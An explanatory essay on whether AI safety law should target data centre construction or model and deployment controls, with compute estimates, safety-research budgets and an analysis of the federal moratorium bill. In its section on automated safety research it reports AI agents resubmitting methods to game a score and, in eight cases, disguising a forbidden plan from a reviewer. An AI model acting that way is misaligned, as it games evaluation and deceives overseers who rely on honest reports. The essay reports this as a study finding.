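# Whether AI governance should target data centre construction or model and deployment controls

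## What a law can regulate: data centres, models and deployment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on many specialised chips housed in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling plants. An AI safety law can regulate those buildings, the models that companies produce inside them, or what people do with the models. Even people who share a worry about catastrophic misuse, or about AI systems escaping human control, disagree about which of these the law should target. In the United States, the disagreement became a practical matter in 2026. By July, at least 15 states had considered pausing data centre development and at least 100 localities had approved their own pauses, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

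Compute, or computing power, underlies the dispute. It can be measured in chips installed or in operations performed; a single arithmetic operation is a FLOP. The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and running at a given time. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, come from a handful of companies.

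### From the building site to the user

A data centre needs land and electricity, so a town can refuse the zoning, a state can withhold an environmental permit, and a grid operator can delay the connection. Any of them can also agree on conditions, such as paying for new power lines, reporting water use or staying under a certain number of megawatts. New York was the first state to impose a pause, through an executive order that suspends state environmental permits for data centres of at least 50 megawatts for up to a year. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

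A data centre needs chips, and few companies can make the best ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the AI supply chain with the nuclear one. Many steps in the AI chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government can ban chip exports to certain countries or require every advanced chip to have an identity number in a registry. Belfield is most interested in a third option, which is to let companies accumulate chips in bulk only if they obey the government's other rules.

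Next the developer trains a model. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months to set its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine how it responds. A law could forbid training runs above a certain size, or allow them only with a regulator's approval. Milder versions would require the developer to notify the government beforehand, to make a written case that the run is acceptably safe, or to protect the parameters against theft. In Belfield's sequence, notice comes early, and approval like that already required for rocket launches comes late, if the risks grow. Stopping development at this stage requires no change to any building. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed in its October 2026 share prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*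 (2026) reported.

Companies often use a trained model internally before any customer has access to it. They use it to write code and run experiments, some of which may help develop its successor. A law that applies only from public release does not cover this internal deployment. Rules for internal deployment could forbid developers to let a model run research without human supervision, or require logs, safeguards and reports to a regulator. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track how much compute goes to internal use compared with outside customers, because a growing internal share could mean that AI is doing more of the AI research.

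A law could forbid a model's release until independent testers have examined it, and could require the developer to do more tests or strengthen its safeguards. Belfield calls this release gate regulation. The law could also treat the publication of parameters separately, since a model that anyone can download (an open-weight model) cannot be recalled. After release, the law can forbid particular uses, or require the provider to check who its customers are and watch for abuse. Many harmful uses, including identity fraud, are already illegal, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out.

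A permit office acts years before anyone knows what the models trained at the site will be able to do. A release gate applies to a finished model that testers can examine, but by then a thief could already have copied it, and the company may have been using it for months. Belfield explains that governments use the amount of training compute as a rough proxy for what a system can do because they often learn its capabilities only after training, and sometimes only after deployment.

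### The targets, with an example of each

A construction limit is a rule that bans, pauses or caps the building or expansion of data centres. A temporary limit, such as New York's pause on permits, is called a moratorium.

A model-level control is a rule on whether and how a developer may train a model, and on what testing and security the model needs. For example, a law could require developers to give the government a risk assessment before they start a very large training run.

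Deployment controls govern who may use a model, for what purposes, and with what safeguards and monitoring. For example, a law might let only vetted security firms use a model's hacking abilities.

Some rules don't fit neatly into one of these categories. A release gate makes a model's deployment depend on tests of the model. Export controls on chips limit access to compute without regulating data centre construction. The Carnegie Endowment would have the law cover large AI developers as companies, instead of covering models or uses. That mostly changes who falls under the law, because a covered company's duties would still have to concern something it does with chips, models or customers.

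### Why the same chips serve training and use

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Inference is the computation that runs it, whether for a customer or for the company's own staff. The two differ enormously in size per job. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for every token processed. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

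- Training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10³ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

So training costs as much as roughly 45 billion answers. That sounds like a lot, but a service giving a billion such answers a day would get there in about a month and a half. (*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) puts the gap between training and a single query much wider, at twelve to fourteen orders of magnitude. Its figure for a query, however, is close to what a model of this size needs for one token.)

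Training and inference draw on the same stock of compute. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* criticises companies for answering everyday queries on the high-end chips they bought for training. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and serving customers took at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). These figures measure spending rather than computing operations, and total compute spending nearly quadrupled between the two periods. Still, they suggest that a site's use depends on decisions the company keeps making long after construction.

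"Training" also covers more than the final run that produces the released model. Epoch AI found that this run took a small share of research compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, while experiments took most of it. A rule that applies only to the final run would not cover most of a developer's research compute.

Operators cannot move chips freely between training and inference. Training a large model needs very fast connections between chips, while inference on a moderately sized model can run on a single device. It is therefore easier to use a training site for inference than to use scattered inference sites for a frontier training run. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) also notes that Anthropic has warned investors it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if they change.

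A building permit settles very little of this. It can fix the size of the site and its power supply, and from those an official might guess that large-scale computing will happen there. It doesn't say whose computing, or what for:

- The work may not be AI at all. AI made up about a quarter of data centre workloads in 2025, writes Nat Purser, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*.
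- If it is AI, the user may not be a frontier developer. OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.
- The tenant can change. SpaceX built data centres for itself and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.
- The yield can change as well. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the amount of chips understates how fast usable capacity is growing.

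More becomes visible once a data centre is running. Gan, citing earlier work by Heim and colleagues, writes that cloud providers can see whether a workload is training or inference. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and some genuine safety research also has that effect. A regulator can't slow capabilities research and spare safety research by choosing which data centres to permit.

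### Two claims that people run together

Even if the compute already installed is enough for safety research, it doesn't follow that rules should bind models and deployment and leave data centre construction alone. One position in this debate draws that inference. Safety research here means research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, on understanding them and on measuring their dangers.

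If the sufficiency claim is true, it answers the objection that freezing construction would hold back safety research along with everything else. If anything, the claim helps the moratorium's supporters. Someone could accept it and also agree with *We need a hardware moratorium now*, which makes a safety case for limiting hardware because data and algorithms spread too freely for anyone to control.

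If safety researchers need far more chips than they can get today, a limit on construction would hurt safety by restricting their research. This supports the targeting claim but doesn't prove it, because rules on models might be unenforceable, or the time gained by a freeze might be worth more than the lost research. Purser's main arguments for the targeting claim don't depend on how many chips safety researchers need. She argues that developers would build in friendlier jurisdictions and that a pause leaves open what the government should do with the time.

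Even if the stock of chips is large enough, safety researchers may get too little of it. Gan reports that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. Anthropic could double that share without any new construction by taking chips from customers or from other research. Compute may also be the wrong measure. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety progress takes time, even though AI systems that do alignment research would help a lot. *AI pause will likely backfire*, written when GPT-4 was the frontier model, raises the concern that a pause would confine researchers to weak models. That concern applies more to a ban on training than to a limit on construction, which would let developers keep training better models on the chips they have.

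### Who wants what

Supporters of a moratorium want construction to stop until protections are in place. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says the bill is meant to "give democracy a chance to catch up", while the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* focuses mainly on shielding communities from rising bills and pollution. Safety advocates who oppose a moratorium expect it to achieve little and make the politics of AI regulation worse. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* instead proposes starting with transparency rules, building up independent audits and adding narrow interventions where the audits find gaps. Supporters of an internationally verified halt want a treaty against developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), with inspectors monitoring the compute in data centres.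 Opponents of any slowdown include Leading the Future, a political fund that supports rapid development and lighter regulation. It had raised over $100 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

The camps overlap. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* rejects the moratorium but calls for the treaty, so it objects only to this way of slowing down. The split doesn't follow party lines. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that candidates of both parties backed away from data centre projects in the 2026 midterm campaign.

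### What someone choosing a target has to answer

1. How much compute does safety research need, and is it short of chips, of access to strong models, or of time?
2. Which buildings would a construction limit cover, and can a legislator define an AI data centre without sweeping in ordinary ones?
3. For how long would such a limit hold back frontier AI, given the chips already running, better methods and construction abroad?
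4. What can rules on models and their training require, and which dangerous models would slip past them?
5. What can rules on deployment achieve inside the company, with its customers, and with open-weight models that nobody can recall?
6. Can inspectors use data centres to check that developers obey rules on models, even if the law sets no limit on building?
7. Which allies and which backlash does each choice produce, and does it make the next safety law easier or harder to pass?
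8. Given those answers, which target, or which combination, deserves the effort?

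## Working out how much compute safety research needs

Whether the compute already installed is enough for safety research depends on what researchers want to do with it. They might want to study today's models, repeat those studies on every new frontier model, or run thousands of AI systems at a time as safety researchers. These uses need very different amounts of compute, so people who disagree about whether there is enough may have different work in mind.

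None of the authors named so far defends the sufficiency claim at length. It tends to appear as a premise in an argument about construction, so it has no standard version. The best case for it is roughly that published safety projects use very little compute compared with the world's stock, and that a company whose safety team still runs short can give that team a bigger share without building another data centre.

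### What individual projects use

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and one of their common tools is the sparse autoencoder. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list, x, as a much longer list f(x) that is almost all zeros, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original from it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained theirs to make this quantity small:

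‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the non-zero entries in f(x), and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. If training goes well, many of the entries correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. Lieberum and colleagues call the technique immature, so doing more of it may not improve safety proportionately.

Training one autoencoder takes little compute. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours to train one for a language model on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU (the type of chip that most AI work runs on). The 90 autoencoders in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), trained on three models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, took about 114 hours in total on two chips. Researchers can also reuse autoencoders that others have trained. *Detecting and Characterizing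 Planning in Language Models* (2025) used some from Gemma Scope, and all its experiments took 250 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour), which is under three days on the four GPUs available.

Fine-tuning a small model to demonstrate a failure takes even less compute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent study whether training a personality trait into a model also changes behaviour that the training didn't cover. Each repetition on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters took about seven GPU-hours.

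Training methods meant to make a model safer can also run on one chip. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) collected 1,601 such methods and allowed each about 30 minutes on one H200, a successor to the H100, or roughly 800 GPU-hours of training in total.

Gemma Scope is the exception, because it took a lot of compute. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders on three of its Gemma 2 models, using between 4 and 16 billion tokens for each autoencoder, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (over 20 million gigabytes). Lieberum and colleagues estimate that the suite took over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the suite took at least 6 × 10²², or around 1% of the 70-billion-parameter training run worked out earlier. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter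 Gemma 2 model on about 8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb the suite took around 15% as much compute as training that model. It took between 2 and 3% as much as training all three.

One thousandth of the world's AI compute is 20,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. Over a year, these chips supply 175 million chip-hours, enough for 175,000 projects of 1,000 hours each. Published totals may leave out failed attempts, but even if every project took ten times what its paper reports, there would be enough for 17,500 projects. Gemma Scope took about 44,000 H100-hours (assuming 40% of the chip's peak speed), which one thousandth of the stock could supply in a little over two hours.

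Existing compute is far more than enough for safety research on today's models, provided researchers can get access to the chips.

### Keeping up with each new model

One organisation can use its compute to train a suite of autoencoders that many others then use. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) still relies on Gemma Scope, Google's autoencoder suite. The paper's own training runs used at most 500 million tokens, far fewer than the billions Google used to train each Gemma Scope autoencoder.

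But these autoencoders only work on Gemma 2, which was released in 2024. A new model has different internals and needs a new suite. If each suite took about 15% as much compute as the final training run, a frontier company could train one for every model it releases, because the final run uses only a small part of its research compute. It's unclear whether that ratio would hold for frontier models. They are likely much larger than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and even there Google DeepMind covered only 3 of the 46 layers.

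Long evaluations of AI agents may be the bigger expense. Kirgis and colleagues let agents work for six days at a time, and the two main runs cost a little over $1,000 and about $1,200 in model access, plus GPU time. One run is cheap, but Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only during agentic work lasting days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If one dangerous behaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs of a model, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At $1,100 a run, that costs $3.3 million. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, the cost is $330 million.

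These figures are rough. The price of model access includes the seller's margin, and better methods of estimating rare risks, which Chen and colleagues list as a research direction, could sharply cut the number of runs. Still, a thousandth of the stock might not support much of this kind of safety work.

The amount of compute safety researchers need to keep up also depends on the size of the largest models. When companies double the size of these models, autoencoders and long evaluations need more compute too. A construction limit that slowed the growth of the largest models would therefore slow the growth of safety research's compute needs. So the proportion of chips that goes to safety matters more here than the total number.

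### What laboratories allot

OpenAI made the best-known promise about that proportion. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, which would work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got close to that amount. It drew far less, from the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said OpenAI never explained to the team how to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

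Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety research's share of its compute would have shrunk each year, because the promise covered only 20% of the compute the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year afterwards, the promised amount would be about 1.3% of the total three years later.

More recent figures are hard to compare. Gan's figure for Anthropic, about 6%, is a share of research compute in a single week. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer (no relation to the paper by Chen and colleagues), said in February 2026 that "long-term, foundational research" took the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), but that category covers far more than safety. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company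 had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new monitoring systems, in remarks reproduced by the blog thezvi. Mark Chen reportedly quantified the shift in September, telling MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10% of compute had moved to safety. That figure is unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether it includes monitoring, so it can't be used to estimate research compute.

The distinction matters because monitoring uses a lot of compute. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used by the workloads it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it covered everything the company runs, it would take a sixth of the company's total compute. A company could therefore truthfully report a large rise in "safety compute" while its safety researchers had no more chips than before.

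Compute freed from one project does not go to safety research unless someone decides that it should. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments, and within a week the GPUs allotted to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

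To estimate what such a decision could achieve under a construction limit, we can compare a stock of compute frozen at 100 units with one that starts at 100 and grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, close to the recent pace. We assume that 5% of each stock initially goes to safety research. This is realistic because, if customers use about a quarter of Anthropic's compute, 6% of the remainder is between 4% and 5% of the total.

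| Years from now | Growing stock | Safety compute at a fixed 5% | Share of the frozen stock that gives the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 | 250 | 12.5 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 625 | 31 | 31% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 78 | 78% |
| 4 | 3,906 | 195 | impossible |

After one year, a safety team with 12.5% of the frozen stock has as much compute as one with 5% of the larger stock. The rest of the company has 237.5 units with growth, or 19 for each unit of safety compute, compared with 87.5 units under the freeze, or 7 for each unit. On these numbers, anyone who worries that capabilities are advancing faster than safety should prefer the freeze, if the company does raise safety's share to 12.5%.

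That condition may well not hold, and reallocation can replace growth only for a limited time. Matching two years of growth would take nearly a third of the frozen stock, a share no laboratory has come close to giving to safety. After about three and a quarter years, even the whole stock would not be enough. Reallocation is therefore a convincing substitute for growth during a moratorium of a year or two, but a poor one under a permanent cap if safety research needs compute to keep growing at that rate.

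OpenAI offers a different reason to want growth. Its *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* says that growth funds investment in research, infrastructure and safety, and that cheaper intelligence makes people buy more of it. Growth may well provide the money, but the Superalignment team did not get its 20% of compute even though OpenAI was growing.

### AI systems as safety researchers

The project by Chen and colleagues is the most direct evidence on what automated safety research can do with modest compute. Two of its three authors are at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the automated researchers were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five copies worked in parallel on one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Each copy read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained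 a small open-weight model with it and sent the result to a separate evaluator. Before trying again, it could read what the other copies had found. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

The evaluator used three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each one it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that left even one of them unimproved scored zero overall. It disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and it kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

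On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods that the team selected for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The team also had 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spend up to eight hours each developing a method for one of seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans had no chance to revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their performance.

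About 2.4% of the attempts involved cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by luck, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported results came from a cheating attempt.

The compute cost was small. Each agent used about $4 of model access an hour, so five agents running for the full 48 hours cost at most $960 per failure, or under $10,000 for all ten. These figures exclude scoring, repeat runs and tests on larger models. The team also ran 24 agents for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, which adds about $16,000 at the same hourly rate.

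A further experiment came closer to what a company would want. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix the same ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could change only the training data, and it tried over 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which is impressive for such a small dataset. But the audit measured the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, and the team did not test whether the gains survive heavy further training on other tasks.

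All of this requires a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents do without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that tabular data has shifted away from a model's usual data. Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model access and separate credit for GPUs. The papers' authors then graded its work.

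They rejected both papers, with marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments over hundreds of GPU-hours. Some of their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Fifteen rounds of automated self-review never produced an acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

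Neither agent used half of its $3,000 or all of its time, and neither found a good use for the rest, so more chips would not have fixed these papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. Repeating one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result, but the team has not yet tested newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the finding could be out of date within months.

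The two studies fit together fairly well. When researchers can easily measure a failure, compute leads almost directly to progress, and not much of it is needed. Judgement is the constraint for now when nobody can define a score, which is unfortunately the case for some of the alignment problems that worry people most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, citing an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets their errors through.

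### Whether chips, models or people are scarcest

Researchers can be short of compute even when the world has plenty of chips. The interpretability papers above report using one A100, two A800s, four A40s and, for the smallest experiments, some gaming cards. Two H100s would need about two and a half years to produce something on the scale of Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues write that they released the suite because the high cost of training one limits research outside industry. A new data centre leased to a frontier company does nothing for researchers with so little hardware, whereas a grant of a few thousand GPU-hours would help them a lot.

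Safety researchers also need access to models, which more compute can't provide. Before Gemma Scope, companies had trained many of the larger autoencoders on proprietary models, which made it hard for others to build on the work. The experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8 is a clearer example, because the team needed Anthropic's permission to train an unreleased model. A university without that permission could not have repeated the experiment, however many chips it had.

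Skilled people are scarce across safety research. Chen and colleagues describe human researchers' time as the bottleneck in fixing alignment failures. They paid their human participants $150 an hour, nearly 40 times the cost of model access for an agent. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because proper grading takes experts days.

Outside researchers who want to study frontier models seem to be limited more by access to the weights than by chips. Researchers inside a laboratory have both, and their limits are probably staff and their team's share of the budget. Compute is the main limit in fewer cases, mostly large interpretability suites built by outsiders and searches for rare failures. This ranking is based on a handful of projects, and it leaves out people who never started a project because they lacked chips.

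### Whether safety work needs the newest models

One objection to the sufficiency claim is that safety research on old models is of limited use. Daniel Castro argues in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* that more capable AI could give researchers better tools for finding vulnerabilities, interpreting models and testing safeguards, so holding back capability also holds back the means of managing it. Chen and colleagues raise the related worry that a failure may be too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test for it, and then become dangerous in a stronger successor.

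In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for systems that can defend against other AI. In the passage Willison (2026) quoted, he goes on to warn against letting this become an excuse for recklessness. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also wants the industry to slow down and wants mandatory safety rules.

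These are decent arguments for letting safety researchers work with new models, but weaker arguments for building new data centres, since a construction limit, unlike a ban on training, does not stop developers from making better models. It would delay those models, along with the dangers that the researchers want to study.

Some evidence also suggests that research on weaker models carries over to stronger ones. The methods in Chen and colleagues' study worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and Sonnet 5 improved a model slightly more capable than itself. I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, because a factor of 4.7 is small compared with the gap between a 2-billion-parameter model and the frontier, and researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures.

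### Whether automated research makes the demand open-ended

The more serious objection is that an automated researcher turns compute into labour. If a safety team can add another thousand researchers by adding chips, it will always have a use for more. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, OpenAI's president says there won't be enough compute in the world to satisfy all the demand. He was talking about customers, but a laboratory full of research agents creates the same kind of demand. OpenAI already runs 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, although eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents replace. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

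If each such agent needs one chip for its experiments and two more to run the model behind it (a guess, but a plausible one given the cost of $4 an hour), 1% of the world's existing stock of chips could run more than 60,000 of them continuously. It's doubtful that anyone could use so many today. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study tended to converge on one family of methods, with 98% of the proposals for sycophancy using the same basic approach. Larger training sets didn't improve their scores either. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents working on open-ended questions couldn't make good use of the budgets they already had.

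That answer works for 2026, but it gets weaker as the agents improve. Once they can choose good problems and recognise bad results, more compute will always be useful to safety research, so the sufficiency claim fails in its simple form.

More construction would not necessarily make AI safer, because the same agents can do capabilities research on the same chips. If safety research gets a fixed 5% of compute, each new unit for safety comes with 19 units for other purposes. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to progress more slowly than capabilities research, since feedback on capabilities is easier to get and serious alignment failures may take days of agent work to show up. If they are right, expanding compute for both at the same rate would leave safety further behind.

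The argument for building more data centres to help safety research works only if safety gets a much larger share of the new compute than it gets of existing compute. OpenAI made roughly this kind of promise in 2023, but the team that was supposed to benefit never learned how to count the compute it had been promised.

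## Drafting a limit on data centre construction

Safety research could probably continue adequately under a construction limit of a year or two, provided laboratories gave it a larger share of their existing chips. Whether such a limit would make AI safer depends heavily on its wording, and most existing versions were written by people worried about electricity and water.

The most ambitious proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 as S. 4214. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The House bill, H.R. 9442, has the same operative sections (U.S. House of Representatives, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*,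 2026). LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) showed both bills still in committee at the end of August. They lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them and can change the text when they do.

### Which buildings count

The bill treats connected sites under common ownership or control as one data centre, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a campus into small buildings. The site is an AI data centre if it passes either of these tests:

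- **Use:** the site serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
- **Hardware:** the site has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of servers) or has liquid cooling.

The use test has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't define "at scale". The test is also hard to apply to a new building, because the building isn't in use yet and its tenant can change later. The hardware test is more practical because an official can apply it to the plans.

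Is 20 megawatts a sensible line? An H100 takes roughly 1.4 kilowatts once we include its share of the server, network and cooling, so 20 megawatts supports about 14,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed:

- 14,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
- The 70-billion-parameter training run worked out earlier (6 × 10²⁴ FLOP) would take about two weeks.
- A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, around five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, would take about seven months.

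A site just below the limit could therefore train a fairly capable model, but it would be slow for frontier work. A fixed power limit will allow more computing over time, because newer chips do more computing per watt. A drafter could require the regulator to lower the limit every year or two, or could define it by computing capacity instead.

The rack test is much less precise. Its 20-kilowatt threshold is low, since Nvidia's recent AI racks draw over 100 kilowatts. A bank's 25-megawatt data centre full of ordinary servers would fall under the ban if just one rack could draw 20 kilowatts. Nat Purser objects in Asterisk that cloud and enterprise data centres share the features the bill uses to identify AI ones, and she is right about this text.

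Raising the threshold to 100 kilowatts per rack would exempt most ordinary sites, but an AI developer could then stay below it by spreading its chips over more racks, though its system would run somewhat slower. A better test would be the proportion of the site's power that goes to dense racks. Counting AI chips would be even more direct, although the number can change soon after an inspection.

New York's executive order of July 2026 avoids having to identify AI by applying to any data centre able to use at least 50 megawatts, except those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The exemption covers Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities and research institutes. By the arithmetic above, a site just under 50 megawatts could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about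 three months, so this threshold is rather high if the aim is to restrain frontier training.

The research exemption is worth copying, since academic safety researchers are short of chips. The federal bill has no exemptions, so it would halt construction of a large university cluster along with OpenAI's. But a federal exemption should depend on who operates the site. Frontier developers spend much of their compute on research, so without that condition a company could describe its next training cluster as a research facility.

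### Whether upgrades count

Under the federal bill, neither construction nor "upgrading" may "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" extends the ban to half-finished sites. "Upgrading" could matter even more, but the bill doesn't define it.

Suppose a company has a 100-megawatt data centre and replaces every chip with one that does twice as much work per watt. The site's compute doubles, though the building and its power supply stay the same. If this doesn't count as an upgrade under the bill, existing sites can keep adding compute. It probably does count, because the bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks. But then a company might also break the law by replacing a failed chip with a newer model.

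A clear rule would allow chips to be replaced as long as the site's total computing capacity stays the same. It would be hard to enforce because satellites can photograph new buildings, but inspectors have to go inside to see which chips are installed.

New York's order covers the construction and expansion of data centres (Davis Polk, 2026) and works through environmental permits. An operator that already has its permits could presumably install better chips without further approval. That makes sense for a state concerned about its grid, but a limit meant to slow AI would be much weaker if it allowed such upgrades.

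### Who has the power to stop the work

The federal bill bans construction outright and makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for checking compliance. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill sets no fine for violating the ban, and the Department of Energy doesn't issue ordinary building permits. A court could presumably order a company to stop, but a serious draft would specify the penalty and who can seek it.

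The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre. The bill lists eleven items that the reports must cover, including water use, noise, cooling chemicals and wages. The list omits the number of chips, who uses them, and whether they run training or inference, though the Secretary could add these because the list is only a minimum. The bill's findings quote warnings about human extinction, but the required items include almost nothing that an AI safety regulator needs.

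States have acted through approvals they already control. The table shows the main examples and the federal bill as of early December 2026, except where another date appears.

| Measure | Size covered | What it stops | What ends it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling, or any site running AI "at scale" | Construction and upgrades | New laws meeting its conditions | In committee (end of August) |
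| New York's order | 50 MW and above | Discretionary state environmental permits | A final environmental impact statement | In force |
| Maine's LD 307 | Over 20 MW | State and local approvals | November 2027 | Vetoed; supporters plan new legislation |
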